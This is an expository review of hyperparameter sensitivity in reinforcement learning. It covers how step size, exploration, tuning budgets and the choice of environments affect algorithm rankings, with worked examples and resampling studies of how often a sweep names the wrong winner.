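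Andrychowicz and colleagues also tested entropy bonuses and constraints that keep an agent's actions random during training. These clearly helped only on HalfCheetah, and even there the exact strength of the constraint made little difference. They suspect that a well-chosen starting policy already provided enough exploration. Sweeping only the entropy coefficient could therefore make exploration look unimportant, even though the initial noise has a large effect on the score.

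Gao, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces*, varied exploration noise together with a quantity they call the step size. Their algorithm keeps a weighted sum of its past estimates of how good each action is. In each round, it trains a network to pick the action that maximizes this sum minus a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. Their step size, λ, is the weight on that penalty. A larger λ keeps the agent closer to its initial policy, so it has almost the opposite effect to a larger α. The networks also have a learning rate in the usual sense, which Gao and colleagues list as 0.001.

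The algorithm explores by adding Gaussian noise to its actions. The noise's standard deviation starts at σ₀ and falls in proportion to 1/(number of rounds)^0.3. With the team's usual σ₀ of 1.3, it is about 0.33 in round 100 and 0.16 in round 1,000. The grid covered five tasks, with five seeds for each setting. More noise worked better on Hopper, Walker2d and BipedalWalker, where the robot must keep its balance. Less noise and a larger λ worked better on Ant and HalfCheetah, which the team classes as four-legged.

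Gao and colleagues attribute this to the robots' stability. A robot that falls over easily needs to try many movements to learn to stay upright, while one with several points of contact with the ground is already stable and gains more from staying close to its initial policy. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately, and the grid has no confidence intervals. They also report that a broad region of settings worked reasonably well, even though the best settings differed between tasks.

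Gao and colleagues also held the noise constant in another set of runs, with three seeds per setting. Constant noise worked well on some tasks, including Hopper and Walker2d, but no single level suited all five tasks. They argue that decreasing noise is more robust because it passes through a range of levels. That is useful in a run of fixed length, but in continual learning the schedule has the same weakness as one that lowers DQN's ε almost to zero.

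The grid covers only one algorithm, so it can't show a rank reversal. But it raises questions about the same paper's comparison with PPO, which used one fixed setting of the new algorithm for every task. Gao and colleagues chose σ₀ and λ on Hopper and Walker2d, two of the benchmark tasks, and took PPO's settings from a well-tuned software library. The new algorithm beat PPO by 2,944 to 2,330 on Hopper and by 4,367 to 3,277 on Walker2d, but lost by 149 to 252 on BipedalWalker. Better settings for BipedalWalker might have closed that gap, but PPO might also have improved if they had searched over its settings in the same way.

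### When algorithms change places

Andrychowicz and colleagues compared PPO's loss function with five alternatives while varying the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the hyperparameters of each loss. PPO performed best on four of the five robots and was among the best on HalfCheetah. But a loss that is sensitive to its own hyperparameters can score poorly in a random search even if good values are easy to find, so the team repeated the analysis with the best value of each loss's main hyperparameter. PPO was then clearly best only on Humanoid and Ant, and among the best on the other three.

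The lead narrows without reversing the ranking, but the change shows that two reasonable summaries of the same runs can give different impressions of an algorithm's advantage. All settings outside the varied group stayed near PPO's usual values, which may have favoured PPO. The team did not claim that any of the losses was best in general, since some were designed for other conditions.

Omi and colleagues ran the original code of several algorithms with the designers' recommended settings and compared the results with those of their own tuned versions on 49 datasets. BCQ was ahead of implicit Q-learning (IQL), another offline algorithm, in the original versions, but IQL was ahead after tuning by both the interquartile mean and the average shortfall from a score of 1.

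But the tuned versions also used different code, so tuning may not be the whole explanation. A 2019 study by Engstrom and colleagues, cited by Andrychowicz and colleagues, attributed most of PPO's advantage over TRPO, an older algorithm, to implementation details. A cleaner test would run the old and new settings in the same code. For CQL, at least, the original code performed about as well as the tuned version, and CQL still came last in continuous control.

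The experiment on tuning budgets gives better evidence because the code and data stay the same. Omi and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure how closely the rankings from smaller searches matched the ranking from the full search. Ignoring ties, τ is the share of algorithm pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means the rankings are identical, and a τ of 0.8 means they differ on one pair in ten.

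In continuous control, most of the improvement in scores came within the first 25 to 50 settings, but the ranking took longer to settle. A researcher who stopped tuning when the scores levelled off could therefore publish a ranking that further tuning would change. On Atari, the ranking became fairly stable after 10 to 25 settings while the scores kept rising, so rising scores don't necessarily mean that the ranking will change.

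This is direct evidence that the amount of tuning can change how algorithms rank, but it doesn't show that most published rankings are wrong. The strongest algorithms often had similar overall scores, so a small change could swap their ranks. The experiment also varied many hyperparameters at once, so it doesn't show how many of the swaps came from the learning rate.

The choice of datasets could change the winner even when every algorithm was tuned on every dataset. Omi and colleagues drew thousands of random subsets from the 57 continuous-control datasets. ACT won on the full collection, but a different algorithm won by both measures in 25% of the subsets with 10 datasets and in 15% of those with 20. By searching the subsets, they found some in which ACT ranked first, others in which Decision Transformer did and others in which BCQ did. Different tasks may therefore explain why two papers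 rank the same algorithms differently, just as different settings may.

*The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Young, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) contains the sweep closest to the question of step size and exploration. It compares a DQN that learns from a replay memory with four others that learn from imagined experience. Three of these use different kinds of learned model to predict what happens next, and the fourth uses the true rules of the environment. The main tasks were finding the way through random mazes, switching on all the buttons in a grid, and pressing keys in the right order.

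The agents explored with a softmax rule, which picks an action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's estimated value and τ is the temperature. Young and colleagues tried nine temperatures from 0.0125 to 3.2 and nine step sizes from 0.0000125 to 0.0032, doubling each time. If one of two actions has an estimated value 0.1 higher, the agent picks it more than 99.9% of the time at the lowest temperature, 73% of the time at 0.1, and 51% at the highest. The effect of a temperature therefore depends on the scale of the rewards, as it does for an entropy weight.

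The team ran every agent at all 81 settings with 30 seeds each, once with a million steps of experience and once with 100,000 steps but ten times as many updates per step. That makes 2,430 runs for each combination of agent, task and amount of experience, or 72,900 in total for the three main tasks. In a few cases scores were still rising at the edge of the grid, so the team extended the grid, which had a negligible effect on the results.

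This is a strong design for a fair comparison because all the agents had the same grid, which varied step size and temperature together. Young and colleagues chose these two hyperparameters because they judged them the most likely to affect how the methods compare. But they used the sweep mainly to find the best setting for each agent. They published curves for each hyperparameter, with the other held at its best value, but did not discuss whether the ranking of the methods changes along the curves. They also did not tune the step size for training the learned models, which stayed at 0.0002.

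The ranking changes that Young and colleagues describe come from the tasks. In the button and maze tasks, the simplest learned model beat the replay memory by more when experience was scarce. In an open grid, which had no structure for the model to exploit, it did worse relative to the replay memory as the grid grew. The team tuned each agent at medium difficulty and kept the same settings for easier and harder versions, so some of the differences at other levels may reflect settings that no longer suited the task.

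Young and colleagues also scored each agent by how well it performed at the end of training when it always took the action it rated best. Exploration therefore affected the score only through what the agent learned, whereas a continual learner also keeps losing reward to its random actions. If the same agents were scored by AUC instead, the best temperatures would probably be lower, and a method that needed a lot of exploration to learn well could lose its lead.

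## Experiments across environments: tuning for each one against one fixed setting

If the best setting changes from one environment to the next, an experimenter comparing algorithms can either tune each algorithm separately for every environment or keep its setting fixed across all of them. An algorithm can win a comparison under one approach and lose it under the other. Adkins and colleagues devised a measure of how much an algorithm relies on per-environment tuning and used it to test several modified versions of PPO.

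### How to measure sensitivity

Scores from different environments need a common scale before anyone can average them. In this experiment, a good setting of PPO earned an average return of about 2,300 on HalfCheetah but only about 33 on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot. A plain average would mostly reflect HalfCheetah. Adkins and colleagues therefore take each setting's AUC, averaged over its runs, and rescale it within each environment:

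normalized score = (score − p₅) / (p₉₅ − p₅)

Here p₅ and p₉₅ are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the scores from all the algorithms and settings in that environment. A score at the 5th percentile becomes 0 and one at the 95th becomes 1, so the best settings can score above 1. The researchers used percentiles instead of the lowest and highest scores because percentiles vary less by chance.

They then define an algorithm's sensitivity as

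sensitivity = mean of the best scores in each environment − best mean score of any single setting

The first term is the score with per-environment tuning. The second is the highest average score across the environments for any single setting. Sensitivity can't be negative, because per-environment tuning could always pick the same setting everywhere.

In this invented example, two algorithms each have two settings, and the numbers are normalized scores.

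| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A, setting 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Algorithm A, setting 2 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Algorithm B, setting 1 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.675 |
| Algorithm B, setting 2 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.675 |

Agent A outscores agent B by 0.90 to 0.70 when both are tuned for each environment, but B leads by 0.675 to 0.60 when each uses one fixed setting across environments. Sensitivity, the drop in score from per-environment tuning to the fixed setting, is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 for A and 0.70 − 0.675 = 0.025 for B.

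An engineer who can retune for each environment should prefer A, and one who has to use a single setting should prefer B. The designer of a continual learner is closer to the second case, because nobody would be there to switch settings if environment 1 turned into environment 2 while the agent was running. But the scores in such a table come from agents that start afresh in each environment, so they don't measure how well an agent copes with the change.

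### The performance-sensitivity plane

Adkins and colleagues plot each algorithm's sensitivity on the horizontal axis and its per-environment tuned score on the vertical axis. They put a reference algorithm at the centre, draw a line with a slope of 1 through it, and distinguish five regions of the plot. The last two columns of the table below compare an algorithm in each region with the reference.

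| Region | Tuned score and sensitivity | With per-environment tuning | With a fixed setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Score higher, sensitivity lower | Better | Better |
| 2 | Score higher, sensitivity higher by less | Better | Better |
| 3 | Score lower, sensitivity lower by more | Worse | Better |
| 4 | Score higher, sensitivity higher by more | Better | Worse |
| 5 | Score lower, sensitivity higher | Worse | Worse |

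The last column follows from the definition of sensitivity, which is an algorithm's tuned score minus its score with the best fixed setting. Points on the diagonal therefore have the same fixed-setting score as the reference, and points above it have a higher one. In Regions 3 and 4, the algorithm and the reference switch ranks between tuned and fixed settings. If B is the reference in the example, A falls in Region 4, because its tuned score is 0.20 higher and its sensitivity is 0.275 higher.

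Two algorithms can have the same sensitivity even if one needs one hyperparameter retuned for each environment and the other needs dozens. Adkins and colleagues therefore add a second measure, effective hyperparameter dimensionality. This is the smallest number of hyperparameters an experimenter must retune per environment to reach at least 95% of the fully tuned score, while the others keep their values from the best fixed setting.

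In the example, the 95% thresholds are 0.855 for A and 0.665 for B. B's fixed setting scores 0.675, so its effective dimensionality is zero. A's fixed setting scores 0.60, so A needs at least one hyperparameter retuned. If its two settings differ only in step size, retuning the step size is enough.

### What normalization did to PPO

Researchers often rescale quantities inside PPO to try to make it easier to tune. Rewards can be hundreds of times larger in one environment than in another, and rescaling should let the same step sizes and entropy coefficient work in both. Adkins and colleagues tested six such modifications, four of them from DreamerV3, a 2023 algorithm. Three of the six rescale the advantage, which is PPO's estimate of how much better an action was than the agent's usual behaviour in that state. Two others use the symlog function, sign(x) ln(|x| + 1), which compresses large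 numbers, turning 1,000 into 6.9 and −1,000 into −6.9.

The sweep covered all 625 combinations of four hyperparameters with five values each. PPO trains a policy network (the actor) and a value network (the critic), and each had its own step size, ranging from 0.00001 to 0.1 in factors of ten. The entropy coefficient ranged from 0.001 to 10, also in factors of ten. The fourth hyperparameter, λ, controls how much weight PPO gives later rewards when it estimates returns, and ranged from 0.1 to 0.9.

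The team ran plain PPO and the six modified versions at every setting on Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Swimmer and Walker2d, using Brax, a simulator that runs on graphics processors. Each combination had 200 runs of 3 million steps, for a total of over 4.3 million runs and 13 trillion steps. The results below use plain PPO as the reference.

| Modification | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per-minibatch advantage normalization | Subtracts the mean advantage of each small batch and divides by the standard deviation | Region 2 |
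| Advantage percentile scaling | Divides advantages by a running estimate of the spread of returns | Region 4 |
| Lower-bounded percentile scaling | Does the same, but never divides by less than a set minimum | Region 4 |
| Value target symlog | Compresses the values that the critic learns to predict | Region 5 |
| Observation normalization | Rescales observations using their running mean and standard deviation | No clear difference |
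| Observation symlog | Compresses observations | No clear difference |

No modification both raised the tuned score and lowered sensitivity. All three forms of advantage normalization raised both. For the two forms of percentile scaling, sensitivity rose more than the tuned score did. By the arithmetic of the plane, they beat plain PPO with per-environment tuning but lose to it with a fixed setting. This is a real case of the reversal in the invented example, with the same grid and number of runs for every version. The evidence is a little indirect, because the published confidence intervals cover the tuned score and sensitivity separately, not the fixed-setting score.

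The average also hides differences between robots. Adkins and colleagues list the return of one setting, apparently the best, for each version and robot. On Walker2d, the three forms of advantage normalization scored between 825 and 847, compared with 761 for plain PPO. On Ant, they scored between 35 and 37, compared with 39 for plain PPO. So a user who cared only about Ant would have no reason to normalize advantages, even after tuning.

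Whether plain PPO or percentile scaling ranked higher also depended on how many hyperparameters the experimenter retuned for each robot. The two forms of percentile scaling lie in the same region of the plane, but the lower-bounded form scored higher when the experimenter retuned only a few hyperparameters. For each version, the team found the best sets of one, two and three hyperparameters to retune. In the versions below, each larger set contains the smaller one, so the results form an order of priority.

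| | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | λ | Entropy coefficient | Critic step size | Actor step size |
| Per-minibatch normalization | λ | Critic step size | Entropy coefficient | Actor step size |
| Percentile scaling, both forms | Critic step size | λ | Actor step size | Entropy coefficient |

Percentile scaling appears to have done part of what its designers intended, since the entropy coefficient fell from second to last in importance to retune. But the step sizes became more important to retune. The choice of which hyperparameters to sweep can therefore favour one version over another. For example, retuning only the critic step size for each robot would include the most useful adjustment for percentile scaling but leave out the two that most help plain PPO.

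Earlier work had compared some of these modifications without tuning. According to Adkins and colleagues, a 2023 study by Sullivan and colleagues applied DreamerV3's techniques to PPO and found value target symlog among the most useful where rewards were not clipped. In the tuned comparison, value target symlog lowered the score. Tuning may not fully explain the difference, because the earlier study reported its clearest benefits on Atari games. Adkins and colleagues also suggest that reward sizes may not have varied enough across their five robots for symlog to help.

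### Weak points in the measure

The sensitivity measure takes only the best settings into account. If an algorithm works very well with a step size of 0.001 in every environment and fails at every other value, its sensitivity is zero, because one fixed setting is best everywhere. Yet a user who guesses the step size will probably choose a value that fails. The measure shows whether good settings work across environments, but not how easy they are to find. A sensitivity curve for each environment would show how narrow the range of good step sizes is.

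The treatment of failed runs may have made some versions look better than they were. Adkins and colleagues dropped any setting at which an algorithm diverged in more than 10% of runs, and they averaged the other settings over only the runs that did not diverge. Suppose a setting scores 100 in 92% of its runs and diverges in the rest, scoring 0. A user would get 92 on average, but this procedure gives the setting 100, the same score as one that reaches 100 in every run.

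Sensitivity also depends on which settings are in the grid. With only one setting, every algorithm would have a sensitivity of zero. As long as the scale stays the same, adding settings can raise the tuned score and the fixed-setting score but not lower them. One may rise more than the other, so sensitivity can go up or down. The step sizes in this study were ten times apart, so the grid could miss narrow performance peaks at different step sizes for different robots. This could make an algorithm look both weaker and less sensitive than it is.

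Even settings that nobody would choose can affect the result, because they help determine the percentiles. Suppose adding more poor settings to the grid doubled the distance between p₅ and p₉₅ in environment 1 of the invented example and left environment 2 unchanged. All differences between normalized scores in environment 1 would halve. With setting 2, A would then trail B by 0.175 in environment 1 and still lead by 0.20 in environment 2, so A would win with a fixed setting too. Adkins and colleagues acknowledge that both the grid and the normalization method can change their measures.

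They also warn that someone could make an algorithm look less sensitive by adding easy environments where every setting does well. If A and B also ran in two environments where every setting scored 1, A's sensitivity would fall from 0.30 to 0.15. Normalization partly counteracts this by stretching small differences within an environment. Robot tasks differ a lot in how much the settings matter. *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters* (2026) reports that the learning rate and the discount factor had large effects on HalfCheetah and small ones on InvertedPendulum, a simple balancing task. That study tested agents in a different simulator from the one they trained in, so its results reflect transfer between simulators as well as learning.

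The PPO study used only five robots, and they are fairly similar. Adkins and colleagues consider the similarity part of the finding, since sensitivity was substantial even among related tasks. They also repeated the analysis leaving out each robot in turn. The exact values shifted, but most versions of PPO stayed in the same region relative to plain PPO.

This is good evidence that no single robot produced the result, but leaving out one walking robot can't show what would happen on a different kind of task. Omi and colleagues found that the kind of task can matter a great deal. They grouped their continuous-control datasets by who or what had produced the data, such as human operators, scripted controllers or trained agents. The rankings of their ten algorithms agreed less between these groups than between random groups of the same sizes, with an average Kendall's τ of about 0.17 compared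 with 0.26. Most of the groups had only four to eight datasets, so the exact figures are uncertain. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because the team had tuned every algorithm on every dataset.

### Whether good settings carry over between agents, budgets and games

Adkins and colleagues compared versions of an algorithm, while Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024) compared values of individual hyperparameters. Their paper, *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, examines whether the best values stay the same when the agent, the amount of training or the game changes. An earlier study on simple control tasks, *Lifting the veil on hyper-parameters for value-based deep reinforcement learning*, found that the importance of a hyperparameter varied between environments.

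Ceron and colleagues trained two descendants of DQN, DrQ(ε) and Data-Efficient Rainbow, on 26 Atari games. Both algorithms were designed to learn from little data. Training lasted 400,000 frames in one set of experiments and 40 million in another, with five seeds each. The team ran about 108,000 experiments in total.

Their consistency score works in four steps:

1. For one hyperparameter, rank the values tried from best to worst in each condition, such as each game. Values whose confidence intervals overlap share an average rank.
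2. For each value, subtract its best rank from its worst rank across the conditions.
3. Divide by the number of values minus one, so that moving from first place to last counts as 1.
4. Average over all the values.

A score of 0 means the order never changes, and a higher score means less consistency. Suppose three step sizes rank 1, 2, 3 in one game and 2, 1, 3 in another. The first two each move one place out of a possible two, and the third doesn't move, so the score is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.33.

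Ceron and colleagues conclude that good hyperparameter values mostly carry over between the two agents, but mostly not between the two amounts of training, and not between games. The scores were below 0.5 for every hyperparameter when they compared agents, and highest when they compared games.

The score tends to rise with the number of conditions. If the order of five values were random in each condition, with no ties, the score would average 0.4 across two agents and almost 1 across 26 games. Even if the order were completely reversed between two agents, the score would be only 0.6. So a score below 0.5 is weak evidence that settings carry over between agents, and the higher scores between games partly reflect the larger number of games.

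The results for individual games are better evidence that the best setting differs between games. For DrQ(ε) after 40 million frames, a batch size of 4 was the best of those tried on Asterix, Breakout, Gopher and Seaquest, and the worst on almost every other game. For Data-Efficient Rainbow, a discount factor of 0.99 was best on 12 games and worst on Private Eye. The usual target for Data-Efficient Rainbow is the sum of ten steps of actual reward and an estimate of the rest. In an extreme case, using only one step improved its score on Gopher about 28-fold.

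The best settings also depended on the amount of training. With 400,000 frames, updating the network after every step worked best and updating it after every six steps did poorly, but the order reversed with 40 million frames. The best value of Adam's small constant, c, was below 0.00015 in the short runs and about 0.015 in the long ones. A larger c shrinks Adam's updates, so this result is partly about step size even though the learning rate did not change. It also suggests that tuning a continual learner on a short trial may produce unsuitable values for hyperparameters that designers rarely think of as step sizes.

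Ceron and colleagues found that batch size and the number of reward steps in the target were the least consistent between agents in the long runs. Between amounts of training, Adam's c and the time between updates seemed most critical to retune. The team did not single out the learning rate or the exploration rate, ε, in either comparison, but given the values tested, this does not show that they are safe to leave alone.

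The nine learning rates tested ranged from 0.00001 to 10, and five were 0.1 or higher, far too large for a typical network trained with Adam. If those five always tied for last place, they would add nothing to the score, which would be only about 0.17 even if the other four changed places at random across the 26 games. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning (2024)* gives more direct evidence that step size matters, since some of DQN's sensitivity curves ran in nearly opposite directions in different environments.

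The team tried final exploration rates (ε) of 0, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.1. Because ε usually starts high and falls to its final value, even an agent with a final ε of 0 explores early in training. The sweep therefore mainly tests how much an agent should explore later in training. Each game keeps the same rules and rewards throughout, so these experiments can't measure how much a continual learner would gain by exploring for longer.

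The consistency score also ignores the size of the differences. In the invented example, both A and B have two settings that swap places between environments. If the differences are large enough to rule out ties, both algorithms score 1, the worst possible. But using a fixed setting lowers A's performance by 0.30 and B's by only 0.025. Changes in rank alone therefore can't support the conclusion by Ceron and colleagues that no single setting will ever achieve strong performance in all environments. Large drops in performance, such as the one on Gopher, are better evidence, though the study tested only two related agents on Atari.

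*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) draws on both studies to argue that researchers should avoid aggregate results, because sensitivity and the resulting rankings vary between environments. The opposite results on Ant and Walker2d support this argument. But choosing one setting for many environments requires some way of combining their scores. Publishing the score in each environment next to the average would let readers see which environments determine the result.

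### Choosing a fixed setting in advance

In Adkins and colleagues' definition, the experimenter chooses the best fixed setting using scores from the same environments in which it is then judged, which a real user often can't do. The resulting score shows that a good common setting exists, but not that anyone could have found it before seeing those environments. In the invented example, a designer who tuned A in environment 1 would choose setting 1, and A would then score 0.30 in environment 2. The same procedure would give B 0.65. B's lead there is 0.35, compared with 0.075 when the designer chooses the fixed setting using both environments.

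The improved defaults that Omi and colleagues built achieved about half of the gain from full tuning in environments that were not used to choose them. To see why they worked, the team took the best quarter of settings in each of a group of other environments and, for each hyperparameter, found the region where 80% of the good values were concentrated. Defaults built without using a given environment fell inside its regions 61% to 83% of the time, depending on the algorithm. The software library's defaults did so 33% to 63% of the time, often no better than picking a value at random from the search range.

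Good values for individual hyperparameters overlap between environments, but a complete setting needs good values for many hyperparameters at once. If an algorithm had ten hyperparameters and each default had an independent 75% chance of being good, all ten would be good only about 6% of the time. Not all hyperparameters matter equally, so a setting can perform well with a few poor values. But a poor value for one of the few that matter, such as the learning rate on Atari, could be enough to put a strong algorithm behind a weaker one.

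## Resampling studies: how often a sweep names the wrong winner

A score in a sweep is an average over a few runs, and different seeds would have given a different average. So even with a good grid and suitable environments, a sweep can pick a poor setting, exaggerate the score of the one it picks, or put two algorithms in the wrong order. Researchers can measure how often this happens by resampling, which means running every setting hundreds of times, drawing small samples from those runs, and counting how often a small sample leads to a different conclusion from the full set.

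### Why the winning score is too high

If a designer tests 15 equally good settings, some average scores will be too high by luck and others too low, and the designer will keep the highest. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the highest of the 15 averages exceeds the true value by 1.74 standard errors on average. With ten runs per setting, the standard error is the standard deviation of single runs divided by √10, so the excess is about 0.55 run standard deviations. The table gives the excess for other cases.

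| | 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 equal settings | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 60 equal settings | 1.34 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

With ten runs, an algorithm tested at 60 settings gains 0.18 standard deviations over an identical one tested at 15. That may look harmless, but the highest of 75 equally good averages falls in the larger group with probability 60/75. The algorithm with more settings therefore wins 80% of the time. Extra runs shrink its false lead but don't make it win less often. (The published Forager comparisons also gave algorithms unequal numbers of settings.)

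The excess is smaller when one setting is clearly better than the rest, because chance then rarely changes which setting wins. It can be larger when some settings' scores vary more than others'. *Let's Play Again* (2019), a study of Atari agents, warns that picking the maximum can favour the most variable candidate over the one with the best expected score. Suppose one setting has a true average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, and another has an average of 45 and a standard deviation of 30. With three runs each, the worse setting has the higher average 39% of the time.

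Reinforcement learning scores can vary widely between runs of the same setting. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* includes 250 runs of DQN at one setting on Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. About 70% of the runs scored around 20 and the other 30% around 250, so the average was about 89, though hardly any run scored close to that. With only three runs, there is a 34% chance that all of them score around 20. If 15 settings all behaved like this and each had ten runs, the highest of the 15 averages would typically be about 149, even though every setting's true average was about 89.

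In their guide to experimental method, Patterson and colleagues simulated 1,000 sweeps of DQN on Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The sweeps varied the step size, the size of the replay memory and how often the agent refreshed its target network. About 96% of the sweeps overstated the average performance of the best setting in the grid.

### What fresh seeds correct

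The two-stage procedure removes this excess by measuring the chosen setting again with new seeds. It doesn't make the choice itself any better, and it doesn't cancel the advantage of a larger search. Suppose the true averages of an algorithm's settings are normally distributed around 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and single runs at any setting have a standard deviation of 20. The designer tries 15 or 60 settings at random with ten runs each. The expected scores are:

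| | 15 settings | 60 settings |
|---|---|---|
| True average of the best setting tried | 67.4 | 73.2 |
| Winner's score in the sweep | 70.5 | 77.4 |
| Winner's score on fresh seeds | 64.7 | 69.6 |

Fresh seeds lower the larger search's score from 77.4 to 69.6. The designer still loses 3.6 points compared with the best setting tried, because the sweep often picks a different one, and more fresh runs cannot recover that loss. The larger search also keeps a real lead of 4.9 points over the smaller one, because its extra settings include better ones. Two identical algorithms would differ by the same amount if one got the larger search and the other the smaller, so algorithms being compared need equal numbers of settings even when the experimenter uses fresh seeds.

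Patterson and colleagues make a related criticism of tuning with 10 runs per setting and then measuring the winner with 100. The resulting narrow confidence interval describes the chosen setting well but ignores the uncertainty about whether another setting was better. The procedure therefore tends to understate an algorithm's best performance while making the estimate look very certain. It also discards all the tuning runs.

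Their proposed alternative keeps those runs. For each setting, the experimenter draws as many runs as were originally made, with replacement, and averages their scores. The experimenter then records the highest average across settings and repeats the procedure many times. The spread of the recorded scores shows how much the result depends on which runs were sampled.

Resampling is useful for measuring uncertainty, but it probably doesn't correct the upward bias in the winner's score, although the guide presents it as a correction. Each recorded score is still the highest of many noisy averages, and resampling adds noise to them. With 15 equally good settings and ten runs each, the expected bias rises from 0.55 to about 0.76 standard deviations of a single run's score. Scoring each winner only on the runs left out of its resample would largely avoid the problem.

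Some recent papers report results on seeds they did not use for tuning. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) tunes every method with 4 seeds and reports results from 10 new ones. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also keeps its tuning seeds separate and gives each tuning run 200 trials. Neither precaution guarantees a good choice of setting. *Quantity vs. Quality* (2020) points out that when results vary drastically between seeds, the best observed setting may not be the best on average.

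If every algorithm is tuned the same way, the inflation in their scores may partly cancel out. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) found this in supervised learning, in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks, then repeatedly drew 30 random settings and chose the best on either separate validation data or the test data. Choosing on the test data inflated accuracy on every benchmark, but the rankings of models barely changed when all were tuned that way. It was still unfair to compare a model tuned on test data with one tuned on validation data.

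That result is reassuring for comparisons with equal searches and similar amounts of noise, but reinforcement learning comparisons often have neither. If one algorithm is reliable and another fails on most seeds, a lucky sample can raise the second algorithm's score more, even when both have the same number of settings.

### Ten thousand simulated papers

The group behind the guide also measured how often sweeps get the order of algorithms wrong. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning*, present a benchmark that requires each algorithm to use one setting in all environments. The paper is the published version of the Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark, with a slightly different name. The procedure has four steps:

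1. Run every setting a few times in every environment, for example three times.
2. Convert the scores to a common scale.
3. Average each setting's scores across environments and keep the setting with the highest average.
4. Run that setting many more times in every environment, for example 100 times, and report those results.

To build the common scale, the researchers pool the runs of all algorithms and settings in an environment. A run's normalized score is the share of the pool that scored lower. Unlike Adkins and colleagues' scale, this one ignores the size of the gaps between scores. If a pool's four runs score 10, 20, 30 and 1,000, their normalized scores are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

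The test of the procedure compared four algorithms that learn action values. DQN and DeepQ are deep agents that differ only in how they penalize large errors. QLearning and ESARSA use no neural network and instead rely on tile coding, a fixed way of dividing the observations into overlapping regions. The test covered 48 hyperparameter settings for each deep agent and 72 for each tile-coding agent. For every agent, these settings combined eight step sizes, each twice the last, with other hyperparameters such as the size of the replay memory or the number of tiles.

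The team ran every setting 250 times in six small environments, for a total of 360,000 runs. They treated the ranking of the algorithms from all these runs as correct. To simulate 10,000 papers, they drew smaller samples with replacement and tuned each algorithm separately for each environment. They then counted how many of these simulated papers had the wrong ranking.

| | 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
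|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cartpole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Puddle World | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |

Thirty runs per setting would be more than usual in the field, yet more than a fifth of the simulated papers ranked the agents in the wrong order on Acrobot. Most papers report several environments, so they have more chances of an error. Because runs in different environments are independent, at these rates a paper covering all six would have a 43% chance of at least one wrong order with 30 runs per setting, and an 88% chance with three.

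An error in the order doesn't always change the winner, however. Swapping the second and third algorithms counts as an error, even if their scores are almost equal. The table doesn't show how many errors involved first place or how large the differences were, so it overstates how often a reader would choose the wrong algorithm.

The benchmark's own rule did much better. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* reports 10,000 simulations of the full procedure, with three tuning runs per setting in each environment and 250 runs of the chosen setting. All 10,000 produced the correct overall order, with ESARSA first, followed by QLearning, DeepQ and DQN.

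But this was an easier question, because the overall order averages over six environments. Each setting's tuning score rests on 18 runs, and a mistake in one environment may not matter. The results for individual environments were still inconsistent. The rule also benefited from a second stage of fresh runs. The reported compute for per-environment tuning with ten runs was about 2,208 processor hours, which is exactly what the sweep uses and leaves none for fresh runs. Some of the improvement may therefore come from measuring the winner 250 times rather than from using one setting everywhere.

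The error rates also apply only to these algorithms, environments and grids. Two algorithms will swap ranks often if they are nearly tied and almost never if they are far apart. Resampling can't reveal a better setting that nobody tried, or a rare failure that never occurred in the original runs. A failure that occurs in one run in 200 has a 29% chance of being absent from a set of 250 runs.

The study provides little evidence about the exploration rate, because all four algorithms used ε = 0.1 throughout and it avoided environments where exploration is difficult. The runs lasted at most 250,000 steps in environments that didn't change, so the error rates can't be applied to continual learning either. A similar study of continual learning would need hundreds of full-lifetime runs for every setting.

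### What one setting for all environments revealed

In an example experiment by Patterson and colleagues, using one setting across all environments did not change the ranking of the four algorithms, but it exposed failures that per-environment tuning had hidden. DeepQ looked reliable when tuned separately for each environment. With a single setting, it did worse than an agent acting at random in Cliff World and Lunar Lander. The best compromise setting for DeepQ performed poorly in those two environments but well in the others.

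*The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* shows that step size was part of the difficulty, because very few step sizes worked well for DQN in both Cartpole and Puddle World. DQN worked well with a range of step sizes in each environment, so testing only one would have made it look easy to tune. Adkins and colleagues' sensitivity measure also captures this kind of conflict between environments.

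Even within Cartpole, the best step size for DQN depended on what the designer wanted. Of the four values tested, about 0.001 gave the highest scores in good runs, 0.002 gave the highest average, and 0.008 was best at avoiding very bad runs. Papers usually choose the step size with the highest average, but someone who can deploy only one agent might reasonably prefer the safest value.

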